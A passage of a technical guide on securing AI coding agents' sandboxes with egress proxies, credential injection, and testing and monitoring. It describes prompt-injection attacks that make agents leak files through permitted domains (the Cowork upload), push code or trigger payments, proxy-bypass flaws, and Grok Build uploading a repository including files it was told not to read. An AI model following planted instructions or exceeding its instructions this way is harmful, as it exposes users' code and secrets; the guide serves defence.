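
The proxy can read prompts, source code and passwords, and its logs may keep copies. The cloud company Vercel limits this exposure in its sandboxes by decrypting traffic only for domains whose rules require it, according to its *Sandbox firewall*. NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, OpenShell, instead decrypts every TLS connection it detects unless the operator exempts the destination, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* as of April 2026.

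Some programs stop working when the proxy decrypts their traffic. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only the certificate or authority its developers chose, so it may reject the proxy's certificate even when the rest of the sandbox trusts it. Some services also require a certificate from the client, which the proxy cannot present for it. The operator can exempt these connections from decryption, but then the proxy can check only their destination.

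Decryption also concentrates risk, because a flaw in the proxy can expose all the traffic it decrypts. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists such a flaw in an AI proxy from Coder, a company that makes development environments. By default, the proxy accepted any certificate when it connected to the Coder server. An attacker on the network between the two could have intercepted login tokens, API keys, and complete prompts and answers. The flaw had almost no effect where the proxy and server shared a machine, and Coder has fixed it.

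The privacy risk is small for the developer in the running example because the proxy runs on their own laptop. A company that decrypts every employee's agent traffic in one place takes on much more risk, and should decide who may read the logs before it turns on decryption.

### Why the hostname is weak evidence

If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, it has to rely on a hostname that the client supplies. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that code in Claude Code's sandbox might get past the built-in proxy for this reason. Many websites share servers, and a server may choose the site from a second name inside the encrypted request, which can differ from the name the proxy checked.

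Vercel's documentation describes the same limit. Many providers reject requests whose names don't match, and the connection can reach only servers that handle the permitted name. The risk is therefore greatest for a domain on infrastructure that many unrelated customers share. Vercel recommends listing narrow, single-purpose hostnames. For stronger protection, its firewall can decrypt the request and overwrite the inner name with the permitted one. Claude Code users can get a similar check by replacing the built-in proxy with one that terminates TLS.

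### Rules by HTTP method

Every HTTP request has a method. GET fetches a page or file, HEAD fetches only the details about it, and OPTIONS checks what the server supports. POST submits data, PUT replaces something, PATCH changes part of it and DELETE removes it. To block requests that submit or change data, some proxies offer a mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This mode is called `read-only` in OpenShell and `limited` in Codex's proxy. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, the Codex proxy cannot read the method of an HTTPS request in this mode unless TLS termination is on.

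The term "read-only" overstates the protection, because a GET request can carry data out in the web address, as one of the invented addresses in InsiderLLM's account did. The server receives the data even if the page doesn't exist. The risk depends on who can see the requests the server receives. The operators of the Python index can see requests for packages, but an outsider normally cannot. On a service that hosts customers' websites, a customer may well be able to see the requests to their own site.

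HTTP methods are also only a convention, and the proxy can't tell whether a service follows it. Some links for unsubscribing from a mailing list or confirming an account take effect as soon as a program fetches them with GET.

The restriction can also block harmless reading. Clients of GraphQL, a query language, usually send both reads and changes by POST to a single address. Git uses POST to download a repository as well as to push to one, and model providers receive prompts by POST. A `read-only` rule for every domain in the running example would stop the agent from downloading the code or sending prompts to its model.

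Method rules still stop an agent from accidentally deleting or overwriting records at any service that follows the convention, but they protect poorly against leaks.

### Rules by path and content

A path rule can limit the agent to one project on a shared service. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives an example for GitHub's API in which the agent may read anything its credential can reach and use every method in one repository, but may only create and edit issues (bug reports and other tasks) in a second. In these rules, `*` stands for one part of a path and `**` for any number of parts, so `/issues/*` covers a single issue, while `/issues/**` also covers everything beneath it. A stricter version would also limit reading by path, since an agent that can read every private repository can copy material from one into an issue in another.

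The proxy can also check a URL's query parameters. Another of NVIDIA's examples permits a download only if its name begins with `skill-` and its version starts with 1 or 2. If the request repeats a parameter, every value must match.

The path of a GraphQL request shows almost nothing about what the request does, so OpenShell reads the body. It checks whether the request is a query, which reads data, or a mutation, which changes it, and then checks the requested fields. An operator might allow all queries and the mutation that creates an issue, but refuse the one that deletes a repository. If a request bundles several operations and OpenShell cannot parse one of them, it refuses the whole request. It also refuses a request that contains only a reference to a saved query, unless the operator has registered that query. Field names differ between services, so somebody has to write and maintain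 these rules for each one.

OpenShell can also limit which programs may connect to a destination. In one example, NVIDIA lets only `curl`, a common tool for web requests, read from GitHub. OpenShell identifies through the kernel which program opened the connection, and blocks the connection if someone has replaced the program's file since its first use. This works best for programs with one narrow job and adds little for the Python interpreter, which will run whatever script the agent gives it.

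Some decisions depend on facts that fixed rules don't contain, such as which customer an agent is working for. simedw's proxy gives each run a short-lived token that identifies the customer and lists the permitted domains and models. The agent can read the token, so the token must not grant more than that run's rights. Vercel can forward requests to a proxy that its customer operates, along with proof of which sandbox sent them. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, suggests using such a proxy to remove sensitive fields, check a user's rights or scan downloaded packages.

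### Rules that match without blocking

In Vercel's firewall, a rule can select requests by path or method without restricting anything. It only decides which requests receive some treatment, such as an added header. Requests that match no rule still go to the permitted domain unchanged. To block them, the operator has to add a final rule that refuses everything left over. For the Python index, the policy could look like this:

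```json
{
  "allow": {
    "pypi.org": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "startsWith": "/simple/" },
          "method": ["GET"]
        },
        "transform": [{ "headers": { "Host": "pypi.org" } }]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule accepts GET requests for package listings and overwrites the inner hostname. The second refuses every other request with an HTTP 403 response. Only the first matching rule applies, so putting the refusal first would block every request. Vercel's rules for IP addresses work separately from its domain rules, so allowing a wide range of addresses lets traffic bypass the domain rules.

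As of April 2026, OpenShell's method and path rules ran in `audit` mode by default, which logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to `enforce`. If the operator forgets to switch, forbidden requests will continue to go through.

Changing a rule may not affect connections that are already open. OpenShell applies updated rules to the next HTTP request, but an existing stream that it does not inspect continues until it closes. After an urgent change, restarting the sandbox is the simplest way to ensure that no open connection continues under the old rules.

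### The Cowork file upload

Outside researchers showed Anthropic that an attacker could steal a user's files through a permitted domain. The proxy for Cowork's virtual machine allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to work. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's connected folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through that domain to the attacker's Anthropic account.

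The virtual machine's isolation did not fail, and the proxy applied its rule correctly, allowing the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. A rule restricting HTTP methods would not have helped much, because Cowork also has to send POST requests to the same domain in normal use.

Anthropic fixed the problem by using a proxy that decrypts traffic to its service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so requests for any other account fail. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

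This proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers explain that their servers could not do the check because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, could also identify which session a request came from and would be harder for that code to reach. That is probably the better place for it if operators build their own version.

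Anthropic's engineers concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it gives the agent every function available at that domain. Before adding a domain, an operator should ask what a stranger with an account there could receive from the agent. That could be almost anything on a file-sharing service, but very little on a documentation site with no accounts or uploads.

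A permitted server may also forward data elsewhere. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported that the security company AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent leak data through an approved server. AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a patch. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* had no entry on the flaw as of 23 November, but Vercel may have fixed it without publishing one.

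### The branch check in Claude Code's Git proxy

The cloud version of Claude Code sends all its Git traffic through a dedicated proxy. Git inside the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the credential, the repository and the content of the Git request, including whether a push goes only to the configured branch. If these checks pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

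Rules for domains, methods and paths cannot restrict which branches an agent pushes to, because Git sends a push to the same address with the same method whichever branch it updates, and names the branch in the request body. The proxy has to parse Git's format well enough to find every branch in the request, since one push can update several. It should refuse any request it cannot parse.

The check also requires closing other routes to the repository. An agent with a suitable credential could change another branch through GitHub's API at `api.github.com`, without a Git push. The developer in the running example has left that domain off the list. GitHub's own branch protection is also worth turning on for important branches, because it still works if the proxy has a bug.

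Many repositories start automated jobs after each push, even when the agent pushes to the right branch. These jobs run on the hosting service's machines, outside the sandbox and its proxy. The developer should check which secrets and networks the jobs can access, and require approval before they run on the agent's branch.

### A rule table for the running example

The developer's four domains now become five rules and a final refusal. `OWNER/PROJECT` stands for the private repository.

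| Domain and purpose | Method | Path | Account or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api.openai.com`, to call the model | POST | `/v1/responses` | This session's credential only |
| `github.com`, to download the code | GET and POST | `/OWNER/PROJECT.git/info/refs` and `/OWNER/PROJECT.git/git-upload-pack` | This session's credential only |
| `github.com`, to push the fix | GET and POST | `/OWNER/PROJECT.git/info/refs` and `/OWNER/PROJECT.git/git-receive-pack` | This session's credential, and only the branch for the fix |
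| `pypi.org`, to find the package | GET | `/simple/`, followed by the name of the package or one of its dependencies | No account; remove any credential |
| `files.pythonhosted.org`, to download it | GET | `/packages/**` | No account; remove any credential |
| Everything else | Any | Any | Refuse |

Git's command names are confusing because they describe what the server does. `git-upload-pack` sends code to the agent, and `git-receive-pack` accepts a push from it. An agent that only reviews code should have no rule that allows `git-receive-pack`.

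The rule for the model provider may also need to check the content of requests. Some model services can search the web or call remote tools if a request enables these features. Those connections start from the provider's servers and bypass the developer's proxy. The task needs neither feature, so the proxy should refuse requests that enable them.

All the rules in the table require the proxy to decrypt traffic. For the two Python domains, decryption exposes almost nothing private, since the packages are public, and it lets the proxy check the inner hostname. Products such as OpenShell can apply the method and path rules without custom code, but the branch check may need a small program. simedw uses mitmproxy, an open-source proxy that passes each decrypted request to rules written in Python. The developer should keep that program short, because custom components are often the weakest.

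The table will probably be too strict at first because agents often make requests that their users don't know about. Claude Code, for example, contacts additional addresses when it starts, and simedw found that it could hang if it received unexpected replies. simedw's proxy now immediately answers those requests with an error. When a blocked request turns out to be necessary, NVIDIA advises permitting one method and the smallest safe path rather than the whole domain.

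These rules would stop the agent from sending files to the outsider's account on GitHub or with the model provider, but not from committing a secret to the permitted branch. If the outsider who contributed the malicious file can still read the repository, they can read that branch too, so the developer should keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

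## Keeping real API keys outside the sandbox

The agent in the running example needs a key for the model provider and a credential for the hosting service, but the developer can keep both outside the sandbox. The agent gets a placeholder credential that doesn't work with the outside service, and the egress proxy adds the real credential to permitted requests, a step called credential injection.

### How keys end up in the conversation

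Programs usually read API keys from environment variables or from files such as `.env`, and any command the agent runs can normally read both. A key can therefore leak without any attack. Docker describes an agent that needs to connect a project to an online service and opens `.env` to find the key's name. The file also contains the key itself, so the agent sends the key to the model provider with the rest of the conversation. The model may then copy it into a configuration file, a test or a commit.

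Docker cites research by GitGuardian, which counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at roughly twice the usual rate. The higher rate doesn't prove that agents cause the extra leaks, since people who code with AI may be less experienced or check their work less.

Logs are a less obvious way for keys to leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are third-party add-ons for agents, from one marketplace and found credential problems in 520 of them, about 3%. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the problems. In an ordinary program, a debug message that prints a key may reach only the developer's screen, but an agent's loop sends the model whatever a command prints.

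Users also paste keys straight into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that anything in the model's context can end up in execution records, messages to other agents and output shown to users. Cleaning up all those copies is hard, so it is better if the real key never enters the sandbox.

### One request with a placeholder

Suppose the agent's loop, running inside the sandbox, sends the conversation to OpenAI.

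1. Before the task, the developer stores the real key on the host, for example in the operating system's keychain.
2. The sandbox starts with `OPENAI_API_KEY` set to a placeholder.
3. The loop puts the placeholder in the request's authorisation header and sends the request to `api.openai.com`.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against its rules.
5. The rules match this destination to the OpenAI key, so the proxy fetches the key and puts it in the header.
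6. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it. OpenAI's answer returns to the agent.

With invented values, the header changes like this:

```text
Leaving the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4821
Leaving the proxy:    Authorization: Bearer sk-invented-real-key
```

`Bearer` means that the service accepts the key from anyone who presents it. The sandbox contains a placeholder key mainly because, as simedw explains, the providers' code libraries crash at startup if they find no key.

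The proxy can also add the key to model calls without decrypting any traffic. If users set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the proxy's address, Claude Code sends its model requests there as plain HTTP, and the proxy adds the key and makes the encrypted connection to Anthropic. This avoids the certificate problems but works only for model calls. A Git push to GitHub still needs a proxy that terminates TLS, or a separate tool outside the sandbox.

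### What a copied placeholder is worth

Published designs differ in what they put inside the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes using a fixed word, `proxy-managed`, which is not secret. The cloud version of Claude Code gives Git a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's Git proxy. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how the company's agent, Hermes, has a separate token for each provider, which the open-source program iron-proxy replaces with that provider's key. Cloudflare's proxy adds a header to requests that arrive with no credential.

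| Design | What the sandbox holds | What someone who copies it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | The word `proxy-managed` | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Git proxy | A limited credential | At most, the Git operations the proxy permits, if they can reach the proxy |
| iron-proxy in Nous Research's Hermes | One token for each provider | Use the provider's service at the owner's expense, if they can reach the proxy |
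| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Nothing | There is no value to copy |

None of these values works if a thief sends it directly to the outside service. A token matters more when other programs can reach the proxy. On Linux, for example, other containers on the same machine can reach Hermes's proxy by default, and the token stops them from using the keys. The token doesn't protect against a malicious package in the agent's own sandbox, because the package can read it from the environment variables. In Docker's design, the package doesn't need to read the variable, because the proxy adds the real key whatever the variable contains.

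The designs also differ in how they handle a key to an attacker's own account, like the one supplied in the Cowork leak. Docker's proxy overwrites the authorisation header for services it manages, so an attacker's key in that header never reaches the service. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would let that key through, so it also needs a rule to refuse requests carrying any credential other than the placeholder.

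### Tying each key to a destination

The proxy must add a key only to requests to the service that issued it. If it added the GitHub token to every request, every other permitted server would receive a working key to the developer's repositories.

Claude Code can give commands in its sandbox placeholders instead of real keys, which Anthropic calls masking. For each masked key, the `injectHosts` setting lists the hosts that may receive the real value. If the user leaves it out, the proxy may send the key to any domain on the allowlist, so `injectHosts` is worth setting even when the allowlist is short. Claude Code ignores masking settings in a repository's files because otherwise the repository's author could choose where the user's keys go.

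Docker's built-in `github` service covers six domains, including GitHub's site for sharing text snippets. The network rules still apply, so in the running example the token can go only to `github.com`. When a third-party add-on requests a credential, Docker asks the user to approve both the credential and the domains that may receive it.

Rules can also limit the replacement to chosen headers. Docker's proxy does this for custom secrets, an experimental feature, and never replaces the placeholder in the request body. This keeps the real key out of prompts, comments and other content that a service might store and display.

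The service may still send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy looks for custom secrets in responses and masks them, including copies in several common encodings. Docker cautions that this can miss some cases, such as a key that the service splits across separate fields.

### Using a key without holding it

When the proxy injects the API key into requests, the agent can't copy the key, but it can still make any request the proxy authenticates, and those requests can do harm. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, describes this as giving the agent the effect of a credential without possession of it.

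*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere, while in the confused deputy problem, an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own legitimate authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox where one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes that request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

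Keeping the credential outside the sandbox would not have stopped that payment, because the proxy would have added it as usual. *SUDP* (2026) warns that instructions in a README could steer a coding agent with a GitHub token into pushing code to a public repository. A token added by the proxy permits the same push unless the proxy's rules or the token's permissions forbid it. Keeping the token outside does limit how long the attacker benefits, because they have no key to use after the sandbox closes.

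By default, Docker Sandboxes can also forward requests from the sandbox to the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys for logging in to servers and signing commits. Programs in the sandbox can't read the keys, but they can use them by requesting signatures. A developer who doesn't need this should turn it off with the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting.

### Narrow permissions and short lifetimes

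Anthropic learned the limits of narrow permissions while building Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. In the first design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens. An attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

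The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach because they considered it insufficient to give the tokens fewer permissions. Limiting permissions relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve.

Narrow permissions are still necessary when a proxy injects the real key. The key's permissions set the upper limit on what a manipulated agent can do through the proxy, and they limit the damage if the proxy's rules contain a mistake. For example, a token that can change only one repository can't delete another, even if the path rules mistakenly allow the request.

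A short key lifetime limits how long a leaked copy works, whether it leaks from the proxy, a log or a backup. It does little to stop misuse during the task, because the key has to work then. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions of Cowork hold only session tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for users' connected accounts never enter the sandbox.

LangSmith's proxy can request a short-lived key for a particular user from a service that the customer runs, so the long-lived credential stays with that service. The proxy caches the reply for a set time. If the service fails or returns an unusable reply, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

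Docker can fetch a key from a password manager and, by default, caches it for 55 minutes before fetching it again. The key remains valid until the provider or its owner cancels it, so a copy would still work after the cache has emptied.

### Is there "nothing to exfiltrate"?

Credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, as Anthropic's engineers point out. But the agent's workspace is full of other things worth stealing. A Docker workshop by Collabnix claims that "there's nothing to exfiltrate" even if an attacker compromises the agent and tells it to steal credentials, which is wrong as a description of the whole sandbox.

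The Cowork leak is good evidence of this. Cowork's design kept the user's credentials in the host's keychain and out of the virtual machine, but the attacker took the user's files without needing those credentials. Nous Research lists data sent to permitted hosts among the things its proxy does not prevent. In the running example, the private source code stays exposed however well the developer protects the two keys.

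NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026) says that OpenShell ensures agents never see real API keys. The description supports this for model calls, where a router outside the sandbox removes any credential the agent supplies and adds the real one. For other services, such as GitHub, NVIDIA says that OpenShell puts service-specific environment variables into the sandbox. It doesn't say that these variables contain placeholders, so operators should check their values before relying on the claim.

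Anthropic says Managed Agents uses a repository's token to download the code and then wires the token into Git's local settings, so that the agent can push without handling it. Git often keeps such a token in a configuration file inside the repository, where any program in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic says its tokens can't be reached from the sandbox but doesn't explain how this setup prevents it. The cloud version of Claude Code is easier to assess because its separate Git proxy clearly keeps the real token outside the sandbox.

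### Where substitution gets difficult

#### Keys outside the usual header

Some services take the key in the web address. The messaging service Telegram puts it in the path, according to Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets. Google's Gemini service accepts it as a query parameter. A proxy that only rewrites headers can't handle these cases, so Infisical also offers a mode that replaces a placeholder elsewhere in the request. Keys in a request's body cause the same problem. Docker's custom secrets don't cover them, but simedw's proxy can replace them.

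Over HTTPS, Git usually combines a username and token and encodes them as one string, which hides the placeholder from a simple text search. A proxy that writes the whole header itself avoids this problem.

#### Signed requests

A client of Amazon's cloud services uses its secret key to sign the contents of each request and doesn't send the key itself. A client with a placeholder therefore produces a wrong signature, and putting the real key into a header afterwards doesn't correct it.

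Claude Code's proxy can sign the request again with the real key if the user has masked both the access key's ID and its secret. Some requests, including streaming uploads, still fail because the proxy can't recompute their signatures. Hermes doesn't handle signed requests. If a user's Amazon keys are in the environment, the real keys stay in the sandbox. Hermes warns about this but still starts. Nous Research gives the same warning about Google Cloud, where the client uses a key file to get temporary tokens. Newer versions of iron-proxy can get those tokens at the proxy.

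#### Login flows

When a user logs in through a browser, the service returns a token to the program that started the login. If that program runs in the sandbox, the real token could end up there. Docker handles the login on the host for some agents, and normally masks login tokens before they enter the sandbox. An add-on can turn this masking off with the `passthrough` setting, so users should check for that setting before approving an add-on.

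#### Programs that reject the proxy

If the operator exempts a program with a pinned certificate from decryption, the proxy can't add a key to the program's requests. Anthropic suggests giving the agent a custom tool that makes the authenticated connection from outside the sandbox, so the proxy doesn't have to intercept it. The tool needs its own rules because it uses the real credential on the agent's behalf.

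#### Settings that fail open

If a Claude Code user masks a key but forgets to turn on TLS termination, an experimental setting as of October 2026, the service receives the placeholder instead of the real key. The login fails, but the real key is not exposed.

To mask part of a file in Claude Code, the user writes a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, including the secret. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask files and normally blocks them entirely, so tools that need those files to log in stop working.

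### Protecting the proxy's own secrets

Injection moves the keys to the proxy, so the proxy must be protected. Nous Research points out that the proxy holds the real keys in memory, where another process running as the same user could read them. The agent's commands should therefore never run on the host as that user. The private key of the proxy's certificate authority needs the same protection.

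Docker stores API keys in the operating system's keychain if there is one. On a Linux machine without a keychain, it stores them in a file that any process running as the user can read, and prints a notice. Someone setting up a server with no desktop might easily miss the notice.

Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a key. It warns users to keep that command, and any code or settings it loads, outside folders that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could change a program that handles the real key.

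Hermes has a setting, `enforce_on_docker`, that prevents its container sandbox from starting if the proxy should be running but isn't. With the setting off, Hermes starts the sandbox anyway and puts the real keys in it, so a proxy failure removes the protection.

A company that runs agents for many customers faces more risk, because one proxy may be able to use every customer's keys. Cloudflare's proxy can look up a different key for each sandbox, which helps keep customers separate. The company should also store the keys separately from the proxies and let each proxy fetch only the keys for the sandboxes it currently serves.

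### The two keys in the running example

The developer runs the whole agent in a Docker sandbox, here named `fix-test`. These commands store a key for each service:

```bash
sbx secret set openai --sandbox fix-test
sbx secret set github --sandbox fix-test
```

Each command prompts for the value, which keeps it out of the shell's history. Without the `--sandbox` option, Docker would make the keys available to every sandbox on the machine.

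Docker also shows how to reuse the token from GitHub's command-line tool. This is convenient, but it lets the agent do everything the developer's own login allows. The developer should create a new token for this task instead.

| | Model key | Repository token |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | `api.openai.com` | `github.com` |
| Permissions | Model calls, with a low spending limit if the provider offers one | Reading and writing code in this one repository |
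| Lifetime | Delete after the task | Expires within a day |
| What a manipulated agent could still do | Spend money up to the limit | Push a bad change, or alter other branches if nothing checks the branch |

The Python index needs no key, so the proxy adds none to package requests. Git uses HTTPS in this task, so the developer also turns off SSH agent forwarding.

Docker's credential settings match requests by domain and do not check the branch, so the developer still needs GitHub's branch protection or a separate check in a proxy. A proxy should check the branch before it adds the token, so that a forbidden push never carries a real credential.

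## Testing and monitoring the sandbox

A rule in a settings file protects nothing unless the software loads and enforces it. The developer can check that it does by trying a harmless version of each action the sandbox should block. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance* (November 2026), describe testing Docker's sandboxes this way and say the useful part was seeing a real request fail at the network boundary.

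### Tests for the running example

Before starting the task, the developer puts a decoy file with an invented password next to the real cloud credentials on the laptop. They then open a shell inside the Docker sandbox and run the tests below. The first two tests need the full path of the laptop's home folder, because `~` inside the sandbox means the sandbox's own home folder.

| Test | What to try inside the sandbox | Expected result |
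|---|---|---|
| Write outside the project | Create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the laptop's home folder | No such file appears on the laptop |
| Read a decoy secret | Print the decoy file | An error, and no password |
| Contact an unlisted domain | Request `https://example.com`, once normally and once with the proxy variables removed | Both fail, the first with a refusal from the proxy |
| Send a forbidden method | Send an empty POST request to `https://pypi.org/simple/` | The proxy refuses it and logs the refusal |
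| Look for a real key | Print the two key variables, then search the files for real keys | Only placeholders |
| Push to the wrong branch | Push a harmless commit to a new branch called `sandbox-probe` | An error, and no new branch on GitHub |
| Complete the permitted task | Install the package, run the test, call the model and push to the right branch | Everything works |

The last test matters because a sandbox with no network would pass the others. The developer should also check outside the sandbox that the decoy opens and `example.com` responds. Otherwise a mistyped path or a lost Wi-Fi connection could be mistaken for protection. *Network Enforcement Demo*, a workshop exercise for Docker's sandboxes, uses requests to a permitted destination, a forbidden destination and a destination that no rule mentions. The third request confirms that the sandbox refuses by default.

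An error in the POST test doesn't prove that the proxy blocked the request, because the Python index may have rejected it. The developer has to find the refusal in the proxy's log and check that the proxy is enforcing its rules, not just logging violations.

The key search should print only the names of matching files. Many providers start all their keys with a fixed prefix, so the developer can search for that prefix without typing a real key into the sandbox. Running the search from a shell is also safer than asking the agent to do it, because the agent would send any key it found to the model provider.

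Planting an instruction in the repository to see whether the agent follows it mostly tests the model. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, the sandbox never has to block anything.

### Testing limits on single commands

Codex has a command that runs a program under its sandbox without involving the model. On Linux, the first two tests with the `fix-test` permission profile look like this:

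```bash
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile fix-test touch ~/sandbox-probe
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile fix-test cat ~/.aws/decoy
```

Both commands should fail. If the second prints the password, the profile still lets commands read the home directory. Writing the probe file to `/tmp` would be a poor test because OpenAI treats temporary folders as part of the workspace and lets commands write there.

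On macOS, the `--log-denials` option lists the operations that the sandbox refused. In an example from Rose's *add codex debug seatbelt --log-denials*, one failed write to the home directory produced four entries, only one of which was about the file. The others concerned the terminal and a system setting. The list can also miss refusals, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the sandbox refused nothing.

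In Claude Code, commands that a user types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run each test and to decline any offer to retry it outside the sandbox. Users should read the command's output as well as Claude's summary of it. They should also ask Claude to open the decoy file with its Read tool, because the command sandbox doesn't cover that tool.

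Anthropic suggests checking that a credential file is masked by asking Claude to print it. If masking isn't working, this sends the real token to the model provider, so it is safer to test with an invented token first.

### When the sandbox does not start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a network relay called socat. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox, and everything appears to work. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Code showed a warning when this happened, but a warning doesn't help during an unattended run. This configuration uses `failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit instead, and also turns off unsandboxed retries:

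```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The developer can test `failIfUnavailable` on a spare Linux machine that doesn't have bubblewrap. Claude Code should refuse to start.

Organisations can deploy managed settings that override developers' own, but a typing mistake in them can disable this protection. If an on-off value in the sandbox section is unreadable, Claude Code normally applies the strictest choice. But if an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` to `"yes"` instead of `true`, Claude Code drops the setting, because Anthropic didn't want an unreadable value to stop sessions across a whole company.

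The network allowlist can also stop applying while the sandbox is running. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach domains that aren't on the list, unless `strictAllowlist` or the equivalent administrator setting is on. If the developer replaces the built-in proxy with their own, Claude Code's domain rules no longer cover traffic sent to the new proxy, so it needs its own copy of the rules. The developer should repeat the network tests after switching.

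### Settings merged from several files

Claude Code reads settings from these places, from highest to lowest priority: managed settings, command-line options, the developer's personal settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the developer's general settings. When two places set the same single value, Claude Code normally uses the one with higher priority. Anthropic warns that most lists are combined instead.

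If the project's shared file permits three domains and the developer permanently approved a fourth months ago, the sandbox permits all four. A shorter list in a higher-priority file would not remove any of them. To remove the fourth, the developer has to delete the old approval or block the domain explicitly, unless an administrator has locked the list with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

A stray comma can make a settings file invalid. Claude Code displays the error in an interactive session, but skips the file in a non-interactive run. If that file turned on the sandbox, the run loses both the sandbox and the `failIfUnavailable` setting that would have stopped the run. Managed settings are safer for unattended runs because Claude Code refuses to start if it can't parse them. But if the operating system denies access to the managed file and no other managed source supplies a policy, sessions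 start without a managed policy.

When an organisation delivers managed settings in more than one way, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others without a warning.

Three commands help find these faults. `/status` lists the files and managed sources that Claude Code loaded or skipped, but doesn't show which file supplied each setting. The Config tab in `/sandbox` shows the combined sandbox settings, and `claude doctor` lists the entries that Claude Code rejected. These commands don't replace the tests, and passing the tests on one machine doesn't guarantee passing them on another because, as Roy and Narang point out, a rule on one laptop may be missing from the next.

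### Two Linux network settings that failed a test

In November 2026, InsiderLLM tested several ways to cut off an agent's network access on Ubuntu 24.04, and two did not behave as written.

The first used systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. systemd has a setting that blocks a service's network traffic, but when the tester applied it to a service started without administrator rights, all the traffic still went through. Farblos reported the same problem in 2022 in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*, where the setting blocked every test packet for an administrator's service and none for an ordinary user's. Poettering (2022) replied there that the setting depends on a kernel feature reserved for privileged processes. An operator can run the agent as a system service instead, or use a network namespace.

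The second was a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent and refused the rest. It also refused the last packets of other users' connections. Once a program has closed its connection, the kernel probably no longer links those packets to a user, so they don't match the rule that accepts other users' traffic. A rule that refuses only the agent's traffic should avoid this. Tests run only as the agent would have missed the fault, so the operator should also check that other users' programs still work.

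### What to record

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Records of real sessions can show what else the agent tried, and they help explain incidents.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Commands and their results | What did the agent do? |
| Approvals, with their source | Did a person, a fixed rule or a model allow it? |
| Refusals | What did the agent try and fail to do? |
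| Network destinations, including permitted ones | Where could data have gone? |
| Changes to rules and settings | Which limits applied at the time? |

Codex can export much of this through OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs, but the export is off by default. Its records include each approval decision and whether it came from the user or the configuration. Codex leaves out the text of users' prompts unless the operator enables it, because prompts can contain source code and other sensitive data. The records also include snippets of command output, so they may contain secrets even without the prompts. According to Collabnix, Docker's sandboxes record details of every policy decision, including the user, time, session and triggering rule. Claude Code can run a hook whenever a settings file changes, so the operator can log changes to the rules.

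The operator should store these records outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them. The record of network traffic should also come from a program other than the agent. Roy and Narang describe how, in July 2026, a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted traffic from Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found that it was uploading the repository in the background while it worked. Given a 12 GB repository, Grok Build had sent out roughly 5.1 GiB when Cereblab stopped recording. The traffic contained fake secrets that Cereblab had planted, and the upload included files that the agent had instructions not to read. The upload came from the software around the model, so a log of the model's tool calls would probably not have shown it. According to the researcher's timeline, these uploads stopped on 13 July after a server-side change.

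### Combining agent logs with endpoint alerts

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to flag suspicious activity, such as an unfamiliar program reading a password file. An EDR alert can show that Codex started a process or opened a connection, but not why.

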